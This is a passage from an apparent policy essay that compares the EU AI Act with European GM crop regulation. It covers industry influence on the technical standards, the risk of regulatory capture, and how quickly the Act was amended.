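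The technical standards that support the AI Act may matter more than the law itself. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, for example, but leaves it to the standards to define how companies should show this. Writing them involves value judgments, such as how much more often a system may misjudge one group of people than another. Corporate Europe Observatory found in early 2025 that just over half the members of the main European committee writing the standards worked for companies or consultancies, while about a tenth represented civil society. Companies have much of the necessary expertise, but few people outside the industry can follow the work closely enough to object.

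The code of practice for general-purpose models is a better sign of independence. Thirteen outside experts, many of them academics, led the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. Campaigners complained that the largest developers had special access through separate workshops. But Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests the industry did not simply write its own rules.

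Experts without a commercial interest can also define the public interest too narrowly. In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA research. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later demanded regular inspections and a biohazards committee, which the federal guidelines did not require. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about AI, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar and released a set of AI principles. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that this process repeated problems with the original meeting, where experts largely set the terms themselves.

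AI companies disagree about regulation. In 2025 investors and executives linked to OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support American candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. A company that asks for rules, as Monsanto did in 1986, may be both sincere and self-interested.

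None of this proves regulatory capture by the standard that Carpenter and Moss set. Companies had the motive and the opportunity, and the EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI after they lobbied for it. But many smaller European businesses wanted the same delay, and officials had their own reason for it because the standards were missing. The warning about capture holds for AI, but no case has been proven yet.

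### Revising the rules within two years

The EU can revise precautionary rules, although its GM laws were notoriously hard to change. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the 2026 law on gene-edited plants the most radical change to those laws in three decades. The AI Act took less than two years to amend, with about eight months between the Commission's proposal and the new law.

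The difference arose partly because inaction on GM crops left the old rules in place, which suited the governments that opposed the crops, while inaction on AI would have brought the high-risk duties into force on 2 August 2026, before the standards were ready. Even supporters of the Act therefore had a reason to agree to some change by that date, and the change met no opposition comparable to the GM campaigns.

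The Act's review clauses did little to bring about the amendment. The original text requires the Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and to report on the whole law by August 2029. The amendment came three years before that report was due. No company had yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so legislators had no experience with them to learn from.

A fast revision can therefore reflect as little learning as a slow one. The new dates for high-risk systems respond to missing paperwork and political pressure, not to evidence about whether the duties would protect people or cost too much. The new ban on sexual images, however, responded to known harm.

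Australia's 2011 reform is a better example of review. Its regulator had overseen gene therapy research for a decade before the government relaxed the rules for certain trials and left those trials to local committees. The government based this decision on how such trials had gone, though Yusoff goes too far in calling this kind of deregulation risk-free.

Quick amendments also have drawbacks. Csernatoni warns that the EU's turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a standard-setter. Companies that prepared early for the August 2026 deadline spent money that slower competitors could postpone spending, and these early movers may wait longer before preparing for the next deadline.

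The GM lesson about review applies to AI, but with more emphasis on gathering evidence. The consumer federation's 1992 proposal set no deadline. The AI Act shows that a firm deadline can force a decision, but a deadline does not ensure that anyone has gathered the evidence by then. The Commission has only until December 2027, the postponed start of the high-risk duties, to decide what it will measure once they apply.
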